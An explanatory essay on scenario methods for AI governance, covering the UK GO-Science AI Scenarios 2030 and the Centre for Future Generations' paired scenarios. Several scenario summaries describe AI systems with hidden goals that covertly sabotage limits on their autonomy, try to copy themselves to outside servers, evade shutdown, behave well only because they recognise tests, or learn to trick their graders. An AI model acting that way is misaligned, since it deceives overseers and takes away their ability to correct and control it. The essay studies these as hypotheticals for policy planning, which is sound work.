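# Scenario Methods for AI Governance and Rapid AI Progress: Futures That Start from the Same Events

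## What scenarios are, and why some start from the same events

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. People write scenarios to explore possibilities, usually several at a time, and a scenario need not describe the most likely future. Military analysts and oil companies developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Governments, think tanks and AI researchers now use it to study artificial intelligence, for instance to explore how states might respond if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly.

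Some of these exercises describe two or more futures that start with the same events, called the shared opening. The futures begin to differ at an event or decision called the branch point, and each continuation from there is called an ending.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is, and later events can prove it right or wrong. For example, the forecast "Governments will sign a treaty limiting AI research by 2030" is wrong if 2030 passes without a treaty. A scenario is a story, such as one in which governments sign such a treaty after a serious accident and companies then move their laboratories to countries outside it. Even if no treaty is signed, readers may have learned something from the story about how companies evade treaties.

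*The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), 2024) distinguishes forecasting models from scenarios by what stays fixed. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. Their users can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model still treats the whole system as working the same way. Scenario writers allow the system itself to change. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects standards for scenarios from the literature: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to what the organisation expects, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure. A plausible scenario here is one that could happen, even if it is quite unlikely.

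A conditional forecast lies between the two. It gives a probability or estimate on the assumption that certain events have happened. For example, it might give the probability that a company breaks the treaty within two years if governments sign it.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenario studies by what a user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen. Normative scenarios start from a desired result and work out how to reach it, and planners call reasoning backward from that result to the present "backcasting". The typology also counts forecasts as scenarios, though the paper acknowledges that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early developers of the method, would have rejected that usage. Kahn drew a similar distinction between extrapolating from present tendencies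 and starting from a goal. His examples of goals in Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* are world government and total arms control, which he thought implausible but still worth tracing back to the present.

### Takeoff, and the disagreement about its speed

For many AI scenarios, the most important uncertainty is takeoff, a period of very fast growth in AI capability, usually driven by AI doing AI research. Writers measure it in different ways. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output. On his definition, quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) looks at technology instead, defining an intelligence explosion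 as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. An intelligence explosion could happen during what Christiano would call a slow takeoff, because software could advance quickly while experiments, supply chains and regulation hold back the rest of the economy.

The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks and so enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. Improved software can go back into the research process almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Part of the loop already exists. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development work that AI systems carried out by themselves, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

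Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on several frictions. The best studied is diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. Economists call the returns to research effort *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a constant rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. One analysis of historical data found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

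The "nothing else" is a large assumption. Data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Computing power could be the hardest limit. If research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments must grow this way, and the companies hold much of the evidence that would settle the question.

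Unsurprisingly, then, well-informed people disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but disagreed about when this could happen and what governments should do. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

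This makes planning difficult, because the right policy depends on the answer. A government that expects a decade of gradual improvement can watch for harm and then legislate. Chan and colleagues argue that during an intelligence explosion, events would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their measures in advance. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which armed forces work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance, so they recommend combining scenarios with conditional forecasts.

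Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, makes the fullest case for scenario planning in this field, starting with the weaknesses of the alternatives. AI experts give widely differing answers to the same questions, and their answers shift with the wording. Skilled forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened before, but there are no earlier transitions to very powerful AI to count. One analysis found that forecasters on the website Metaculus did only slightly better than chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though another analysis, of different AI questions, was more favorable. When the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and proven forecasters debate extinction risk from AI for months, the two groups' views did not converge.

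Some of that record is old, and better forecasting would weaken the argument based on it. The lack of precedent is the stronger argument. But Convergence Analysis does not propose abandoning forecasts. It uses scenarios to test a strategy against several futures, and since most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, somebody still has to judge which futures are likelier. The scenarios help people decide which question to ask forecasters.

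### Kahn, Wack and the habits of planners

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described the method in *The Year 2000* (1967), in a passage now available as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They defined a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Much of their material was military and dealt with how a crisis might lead to war, how a small war might grow, and how a war might end. Following such a sequence gives the analyst a feeling for the "branching points" that depend on critical choices.

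Kahn and Wiener wanted to break the habit of "carry-over" thinking, their term for picturing the year 2000 as 1965 with a few additions, even when everyone agreed that it would be different. Writing out a sequence of events also forces analysts to deal with details that they can avoid when they write in abstractions. Kahn and Wiener answered critics who found scenarios divorced from reality by saying that scenarios are not meant to predict the future and that a poor one does not discredit the method. But they insisted that a scenario start from some reasonable version of the present.

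Pierre Wack wanted to change how managers at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell thought. Wack, a former magazine editor according to Harvard Business Review (2013), had run planning at Shell's French company before joining the group's central planners. At the time, Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and relied on forecasts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right: managers come to trust them, and they fail exactly when the business environment shifts. Rather than improve the forecasts, he wanted to change the manager's "microcosm", his term for the mental model of the world within which a manager thinks of possible actions.

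That proved hard. In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management one family of scenarios in which oil supply was disrupted around 1975, and another in which enough oil kept flowing. The team included the second family to show managers what an uninterrupted supply would require. One of its scenarios needed three extremely unlikely developments at once, including oil discoveries in every promising region. Management was impressed, but within months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The oil embargo of October 1973 persuaded the rest. Wack was an insider, and his account credits the planners with anticipating the crisis, though not its date. It is thin evidence that scenarios change minds in general, and Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the later research on whether scenario planning corrects planners' biases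 as mixed.

Wack's distinction at Shell between uncertainties and "predetermined elements" helps explain why some scenarios share an opening. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood within days. By 1973 Wack's team regarded the oil disruption as predetermined, so its main scenarios that year all passed through the same turbulent period, "the rapids", and differed in whether governments then intervened or left matters to the market.

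### Two ways to build a set

The most common way to make several scenarios is to cross two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter for the outcome and are hard to predict. In the GO-Science version, workshop participants begin with at least ten such factors and describe each as a line between two opposite extremes. They pick two independent lines, cross them to form four squares, and describe the world in each. They then name the four futures, taking care not to give their preferred one a more attractive name. In a sample exercise on pandemics, the worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) crosses a short or long pandemic with international collaboration or isolation.

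Suppose a planner is unsure whether AI progress will be gradual or explosive, whether there will be one leading developer or several, and whether the countries that host the leading developers will have a treaty limiting the use of AI in AI research. Crossing speed with the treaty gives four futures, one for each combination. This method is quick and its results are easy to remember, but it leaves out the number of developers, so whoever writes the four stories will have to assume one developer or several in each without saying so. Wack had a related problem in France, where he crossed the supply of natural gas with the government's oil policy. His four scenarios restated obvious uncertainties and suggested obvious, conflicting strategies. He thought them useful mainly for learning what to ask next.

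Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. The analyst lists every combination of their values and strikes out those that are inconsistent or irrelevant. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations:

| Speed of progress | Leading developers | Treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | One | No | Keep |
| Gradual | One | Yes | Strike out: no second host country to sign |
| Gradual | Several | No | Keep |
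| Gradual | Several | Yes | Keep |
| Explosive | One | No | Keep |
| Explosive | One | Yes | Strike out: no second host country to sign |
| Explosive | Several | No | Keep |
| Explosive | Several | Yes | Strike out: a working treaty would slow research |

Five combinations remain. The other three are struck out for different kinds of reasons, which Ritchey (2022) distinguishes in *General Morphological Analysis*. A treaty between host countries is a logical contradiction when there is only one host country. Explosive progress under a working treaty is only implausible, and a planner who expects cheating would keep that row and might learn the most from it. Ritchey also allows analysts to exclude combinations on normative grounds if they label those exclusions clearly.

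Real cases are larger. Seven factors with six values each yield 279,936 combinations, too many to read through, so the analyst checks the 756 pairs of values instead and discards any combination that contains an impossible pair. Ritchey reports that this typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. In AI governance, Convergence Analysis cites a study of European competition law with 486 combinations and another, by Kilian and colleagues, with 15,116,544. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started from 512 combinations.

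Researchers still have to reduce the remaining combinations to a number that people can discuss. Kilian and colleagues used experts' forecasts to find four clusters, so, as Convergence Analysis observes, their scenarios are only as accurate as those forecasts. Considering several factors together makes it possible to see how they interact. For example, a planner might prefer slow progress to fast, and AI that is easy to control to AI that is hard to control, yet want fast progress if control turned out to be easy.

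### What "starting from the same events" can mean

Neither method requires its futures to start from the same events. When designers add a shared beginning, they may mean quite different things by it.

In the most literal sense, scenarios that start from the same events share an opening. Readers follow one narrative up to a branch point and then read two or more endings. In the invented example, a writer might tell a single story up to 2029, in which several companies automate most of their research and one of their systems escapes its test environment. The host countries then sign the treaty in one ending, while negotiations fail in the other. The writer keeps the companies, the technology and the accident the same so that readers can attribute differences between the endings to the treaty. Wack's rapids had the same structure, but he built them to tell managers that the disruption would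 come whatever governments did next.

A set of scenarios can also share a baseline of facts, figures and trends without telling it as a story. In Shell's first exploratory set after the French trial, one scenario assumed slow economic growth and another a shift to coal and nuclear power, but all four assumed that oil-producing governments would raise their tax take when they renegotiated an agreement in 1975. An AI planner might likewise give every future the same present-day computing capacity and the same current laws. Teams do this partly so that they need to research the present only once, and partly to ensure that the futures differ because of the factors they chose and not because two writers looked up different numbers.

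In a game, by contrast, designers give different groups the same situation and leave the ending open. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which participants play governments, companies or other actors and respond to what the organisers describe. In a simple version from GO-Science, the organisers introduce an existing scenario and assign roles. Each group then judges the situation from its role's point of view and chooses a response, and the discussion leads to recommendations. GO-Science advises that the exercise works best when people play roles unlike their own jobs, such as officials playing businesses. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) counts such participatory methods among the most promising tools for thinking about AI, provided that they are realistic and draw on data. The futures differ because the players make different choices. If five teams receive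 the news of the escaped system and only two seek a treaty, the organisers can compare the five responses and ask each team for its reasons.

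## The UK government's five AI futures for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five AI futures that officials in any department can use to test their policies. GO-Science wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department to replace a first set of scenarios from 2023. The five futures share a method and a baseline of evidence about AI in 2026, but they have no shared opening events, and each describes only the world of 2030. GO-Science gives no probabilities and expects the real future to combine parts of several scenarios.

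### Six uncertainties and their extremes

GO-Science built the scenarios from six critical uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose ones, and "open-weight" models are ones anyone can download and run.

| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Constraints slow progress; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
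| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI, and the public has limited access | Many compete at the frontier, everyone can afford access, and open-weight models rival closed ones |
| Security | AI often evades human control; malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder |
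| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life, with wide access and autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers, and many new roles appear | AI mainly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over military AI drives conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry continues, but nations agree on shared standards |

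A high score is not always desirable, as the row on labour displacement shows. The lowest and highest scores mark the limits of what GO-Science considered plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means that AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026.

The uncertainties depend on one another. Safety measures tend to lag behind capability, so fast progress makes poor security more likely. Good security can lead to job losses, because firms give systems they trust more autonomy and less supervision.

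### Five scenarios on three trajectories

Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations. For the first set, which had five uncertainties, the team considered only the two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. They used morphological analysis to check every extreme against every other, which left 13 coherent combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 the team kept most of those themes but changed the scores and rewrote all the stories. Because the experts chose for variety, the mix of scenarios does not indicate likelihood, so although two of the five now involve slow progress, this does not mean slow progress has a 40% chance.

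The capability score places each scenario on one of three trajectories to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by then. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
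|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first two scenarios describe AI's abilities in almost the same words, and so do the next two, so readers can see how much depends on things other than capability. In Slow Burn, cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but powerful models are free to download, attackers usually have the advantage, and rogue AI systems have evaded shutdown, so slow progress is evidently not safe in itself. But all five of the other scores differ within each pair, so readers can't tell which of them made the difference.

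The baseline works in a similar way. According to GO-Science, developers currently release an open-weight model about three months after a closed model of equal ability. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have almost caught up by 2030, whereas in Transformation Economy they trail by about 18 months. Both futures start from this three-month gap, but they share no chain of events leading from it.

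### Take-Off, from scores to story

Take-Off is the scenario that deals most directly with rapid AI progress. It scores 5 for capability, with automated AI research setting off recursive improvement. From 2029, the leading systems compress decades of scientific advances into years. The scenario scores 2 for distribution, so few people control these systems. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets the newest systems first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that.

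China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. The two countries are in an arms race (cooperation 1) in which even a small lead could leave the other side defenceless against cyberattack, so each deploys AI quickly and neglects safety. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training (security 1) and covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work. By then it controls critical systems (adoption 4). People still approve major decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand.

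Displacement scores 5. Only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and unemployment rises above recession levels. The economy still grows as fast as in the post-war boom, because asset owners spend heavily and companies invest. In Transformation Economy, too, only half of the replaced workers find jobs, but the loss of consumer spending cancels out almost all of the expected growth. The six scores do not show the writers' different assumptions about who would keep spending. The scores narrow down the story but do not fully determine it. For example, security could also have scored 1 because terrorists misused AI that had no hidden goals.

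### Testing a policy against all five

GO-Science leaves new UK government action out of the scenarios so that officials can add their own policies. If a scenario already included a British law requiring licences for powerful AI, an official considering such a law could not use that scenario to find out what difference the law would make.

To stress-test a policy, officials take it through the scenarios one at a time, using questions from the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the full report on the first set. What in this future would help or hinder the policy? Would people in 2030 consider it a success? Who would gain and who would lose? What would the government have to start, stop or change now to make it work? Officials then use the template in the Office's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) to mark the policy under each scenario as robust, in need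 of modification or unworkable. Finally, they look across all the results for actions to take soon and developments to monitor.

A hypothetical policy pays for displaced office workers to retrain as supervisors of AI systems. It is robust in Augmented Growth, where many jobs open up in integrating and overseeing AI. It needs modification in Slow Burn and Open Frontier because there are few such jobs. It fails in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where most new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Officials might therefore also fund training in care work and construction, and track how many displaced workers find jobs.

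The test depends on the judgement of the people who run it, and officials who like a policy can usually think of a reason why it would work in every scenario. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), which recommends the same exercise, warns of confirmation bias.

Departments can also adapt the set, as the Department of Health and Social Care did. Its team assumed that advanced AI would exist, because they thought the strategic question for the health system was how to use and govern it. They worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and revised their versions after interviewing clinicians, regulators and others. This made the exercise more relevant to the department, but it excluded the most important uncertainty about AI, which is whether such advanced systems will exist. A health plan that relied on highly capable AI by 2030 could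 work in all three scenarios and still fail in Slow Burn.

### What the missing government costs

For every scenario, GO-Science assumes that no regulation, major redistribution of income or public backlash changes the course of events. In the first edition, it conceded that it is implausible to imagine the UK government doing nothing before 2030. The assumption matters more for jobs than for whether AI takes over AI research, which depends mostly on companies and governments abroad, and foreign governments do act in the scenarios. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, tax revenues fall and protests make AI the decisive political issue, yet no British government responds with new taxes, benefits or employment laws. This makes the scenario useful for testing a response to unemployment, but a poor picture of what Britain would be like.

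The rule also has a gap. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes nations have established shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is a Five Eyes member, so its government has presumably agreed to them. This is a problem for an official who wants to test such an agreement, because it is already part of the scenario.

GO-Science offers two further exercises that make up for some of this. Backcasting reintroduces the government's influence. Officials can also test a plan against shocks, such as AI systems passing every agreed safety check and the checks turning out to be inadequate.

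### The first edition and the public

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) researched the first set of scenarios between April and September 2023 and presented it that October, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. *Future risks of frontier AI*, the paper that introduced the scenarios, reported expert estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level or better across most cognitive tasks) that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

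In all five futures, frontier models kept improving, a few companies stayed at or near the front, existing harms grew worse and AI spread further into online services. But each future had its own turning points in 2025. In one, a conflict cut the supply of advanced chips, which pushed independent developers towards systems that needed less computing power. In another, investors pulled out after delays to several high-profile AI systems, causing a brief financial crisis. These events explained how each future came about, but because they differed between scenarios, readers could not trace the futures back to a single decision.

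The team deliberately left out a largely favourable future because most of the experts they consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. This affected how the public responded to the scenarios. GO-Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, had the consultancy Thinks discuss the scenarios with 32 people in three locations. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online. They considered the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, discussed the five scenarios, and then returned to their priorities. The scenarios did not include laws, but the workshops counted laws as constraints so that people could talk about regulation.

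The participants agreed that safety mattered most and should never be sacrificed for capability. They held government and regulators responsible for ensuring safety and protecting jobs. They thought the job-loss scenario was inevitable, but disagreed about whether AI progress would disappoint. They preferred the scenario in which it does, AI Disappoints, and one participant explained that in it "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

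This is weak evidence that the public wants AI to disappoint. The group was small, and GO-Science acknowledged that it had worked faster than it would have liked. Participants also wanted to avoid AI too limited to bring real benefits, but every scenario with highly capable AI included mass job losses or a threat of catastrophe. But participants had expressed more worry than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the gloomy scenarios cannot explain all of their concern.

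### What changed by 2026

The first edition went out of date quickly, as GO-Science had warned it might. At the low end of its capability scale, AI could only answer requests under human oversight, but by 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own. GO-Science cites the research organisation METR, which found that the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and US policy shifted from safety towards growth. In one of the invented turning points for 2025, cheap and capable AI from authoritarian states reached the world market. This resembled a real event that January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

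GO-Science kept the original uncertainties with small changes. It made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because the first edition had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. It also moved constraints such as shortages of data and computing power under capability, and renamed "safety" as "security". The scenarios changed more:

| First edition | 2026 edition | Main change |
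|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | More attention to new uses for existing systems; adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More on the benefits of open-weight models; capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, since mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
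| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | No longer a separate scenario |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

The scores from the two editions are not directly comparable because the scales changed as the technology advanced. In AI Disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks, while in its successor, Slow Burn, they write nearly all code. The scores are also rough judgements. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the scenario itself but a 2 in its comparison of the editions.

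Augmented Growth fills the most obvious gap in the first set, but the merger created another. The first edition had two scenarios with a capability score of 5. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, independent developers released powerful agents with few safeguards. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large company's system passed every agreed check and brought prosperity, but evaluators could not tell whether it was safe or was behaving well because it recognised the tests. Officials had to decide what to do without knowing which was true. In Take-Off, officials read from the start that the system is deceiving its operators. Take-Off is also now the only scenario with very rapid progress, so officials cannot compare it with a future in which AI advances just as fast but remains under control.

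## The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, comes close to supplying the comparison that GO-Science's second set lacks. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells five stories that begin in mid-2025, each with two endings. In Take-off, AI systems automate their own research and run whole organisations by 2030. Both versions of the story share the same text up to early 2030. In one ending the systems go on mostly serving people's welfare, and in the other they turn out to have been pursuing their own goals.

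CFG wrote the study for policymakers, mainly in Europe, and gives no likelihoods for the ten endings. Its researchers started with morphological analysis but made most of the choices by judgement.

### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The researchers began with 25 "parameters", or factors that could shape the course of AI, though their published lists name only 22. They chose each one for its decision relevance, meaning that a change in it would alter important decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains.

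They then cut the list to nine by looking for causal independence. They dropped "upstream" factors, which matter mainly because they affect other factors, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from others. Public backlash went because it works by making a treaty or a halt in AI development more likely. Job losses went because they depend largely on how well AI systems can work alone. The nine that remained are either true or false in any given future:

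| Parameter | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
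| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that reliably gives AI systems the goals they intend, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
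| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most powerful AI |

Nine parameters with two values each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Two values are coarser than GO-Science's five-point scales, so AI that makes research 2.9 times faster counts as no automation at all. The combinations also leave out the order of events. For example, in CFG's Arms Race story, the American and Chinese governments start their rival projects in 2026, well before AI is doing most of the work in AI research. The true and false values would be the same if the projects had started afterwards.

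The nine are less independent than the selection test implies. CFG itself argues that large-scale misuse could make an arms race or a treaty more likely.

### Four exclusions leave 210 combinations

The researchers next looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG prints four exclusions:

- **No automated research and no scalable alignment.** CFG considers misaligned AI a smaller danger when AI is less capable.
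- **A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement.** CFG assumes that these cannot all be true while private companies lead AI development.
- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** CFG finds this plausible, but thinks that futures with misuse are more useful for planning.
- **Escalating US–China rivalry without automated research.** CFG doubts that governments would treat AI as such an urgent security matter without the rapid gains that automated research brings.

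CFG does not give the number of combinations that survive, but it is easy to work out. The nine parameters fall into four groups, and no exclusion involves parameters from more than one group, so the groups can be counted separately and multiplied:

| Group of parameters | Combinations | Excluded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, agreement | 8 | 1 | 7 |
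| Open-weight models, guardrails | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Automated research, alignment, rivalry | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, if AI automates research, alignment and rivalry can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. If it does not, the exclusions require alignment to be true and rivalry to be false, which adds a fifth. The total is 2 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 210.

The printed exclusions therefore remove 302 of the 512 combinations, or 59%, whereas Ritchey says that 90% or more is typical. Unless CFG applied further exclusions that it did not print, its researchers reduced the remaining 210 combinations to ten endings by judgement.

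CFG also defines a narrow US lead inconsistently. In its table of parameters, CFG defines it as less than one year, but in the exclusion it describes the same parameter as a lead of at least one year. The exclusion makes sense only with the table's definition, since no American company can be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. With the other definition, CFG would be excluding a coherent future in which one American company leads all its rivals, including the Chinese ones, by more than a year.

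CFG makes a similar slip with open-weight models. It explains that it left out futures in which nobody misuses them on a large scale, but the formula printed beside the explanation removes futures in which guardrails fail. Both rules leave the same number of futures, though the formula would remove stories like CFG's own Decentralised Mayhem, in which hackers use an open-weight model after others have broken its safeguards.

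Even without a slip, the exclusion on alignment, taken literally, has the odd result that developers have solved alignment in every future where AI does not automate research, though they have not solved it today. In The Plateau, CFG's story of slow progress, AI agents keep learning to trick the software that grades them, and nobody finds a general remedy, so that story seems to belong among the discarded combinations. The exclusions are probably best read as notes on which differences the researchers thought deserved their own story.

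### From combinations to stories

To reduce the 210 combinations, the researchers picked situations they thought any useful set must include, and asked which differences within each would change what it meant for policymakers. One was a US–China conflict in which AI has automated research, the American lead is narrow and there is no international agreement. By the same count as above, 24 of the 210 fit this description. They differ in, for example, whether open-weight models are powerful and whether developers have solved alignment. The researchers did not write separate scenarios for differences that left the basic story unchanged.

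CFG says it had no fixed number of narratives in mind but aimed for no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers. The researchers wrote ten initial narratives, each laid out year by year, and then revised them with outside experts.

To consult experts, CFG borrowed from the Delphi method, in which organisers collect judgements over several rounds. It sent out a first draft in September 2024, held structured sessions in November, and took further comments in writing and by phone until April 2025. It invited people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry. CFG counts 20 experts, but its list has 18 names, three of them its own senior fellows. Several of the others, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, were also writing scenarios of very rapid AI progress, so a resemblance between CFG's Take-off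 and theirs would be weak evidence that either is right.

CFG had assumed that an arms race backed by both governments would end in acute conflict. Expert reviewers suggested that the countries might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry, and CFG kept both possibilities as the two endings of Arms Race. CFG also rewrote one ending of Take-off to include more developers in more countries after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. At least some of the branches therefore came from reviewers and the news, and CFG could not have derived them from the list of combinations.

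### Where the shared openings are

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says on its methods page that some scenarios had similar early years, and that it used the same opening text for those scenarios until "a distinctive event happened". In *The future of AI*, the web version of the study, however, the openings already differ in mid-2025. In The Plateau, a leading European company has nearly caught up with its American and Chinese rivals by the end of that year. In Big AI, European governments are still arguing about where to build data centres. Arms Race begins with politicians and company heads talking about a race that America must win at all costs.

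The likeliest explanation is that the methods page uses "scenarios" for the ten narratives, which CFG later grouped into five pairs. Each pair has one opening, and CFG now calls the whole pair a scenario. The shared text is long, from about a year and a half of story time in Big AI to four and a half years in Take-off:

| Scenario | Endings part in | What separates them | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
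| The Plateau | Mid-2027 | Whether an enormous training run works | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Early 2027 | How far American limits on open-weight models reach | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Early 2029 | Whether alignment research keeps up | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Mid-2028 | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | Hot War; Multipolar World |
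| Take-off | Early 2030 | Whether the AI systems really have the goals they appear to have | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

A reader can therefore compare A Bright Winter with Decentralised Mayhem to see what the training run changed. Comparing A Bright Winter with Hot War is much less informative, because technology, politics and Europe's position all differ from the start. The same invented companies appear in several stories, which makes the stories look more alike than they are. FrontierAI is a leading American developer in all five scenarios, but in one it reaches a technical limit and in another it builds superhuman AI.

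CFG also places the five scenarios on a map with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of advanced AI development in a few hands. The map is a guide for readers, and Özcan and colleagues call the positions approximate.

### A training run in The Plateau

In The Plateau, companies run short of good text to train AI on. They turn to training by trial and error, with software that grades the results, but each kind of task needs its own grader and the AI systems learn to cheat. Investors lose patience, and at the start of 2027 FrontierAI makes a last attempt with a new training method and five times the computing power used for any previous public model. The scenario's endings diverge when this training run finishes.

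In A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly more reliable than the old ones. AI shares crash, and start-ups close or become consultancies. But tens of millions of people still use coding assistants, research tools and digital companions, and freely available models keep prices low. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have good defences. By 2029, most people regard AI as just another useful tool.

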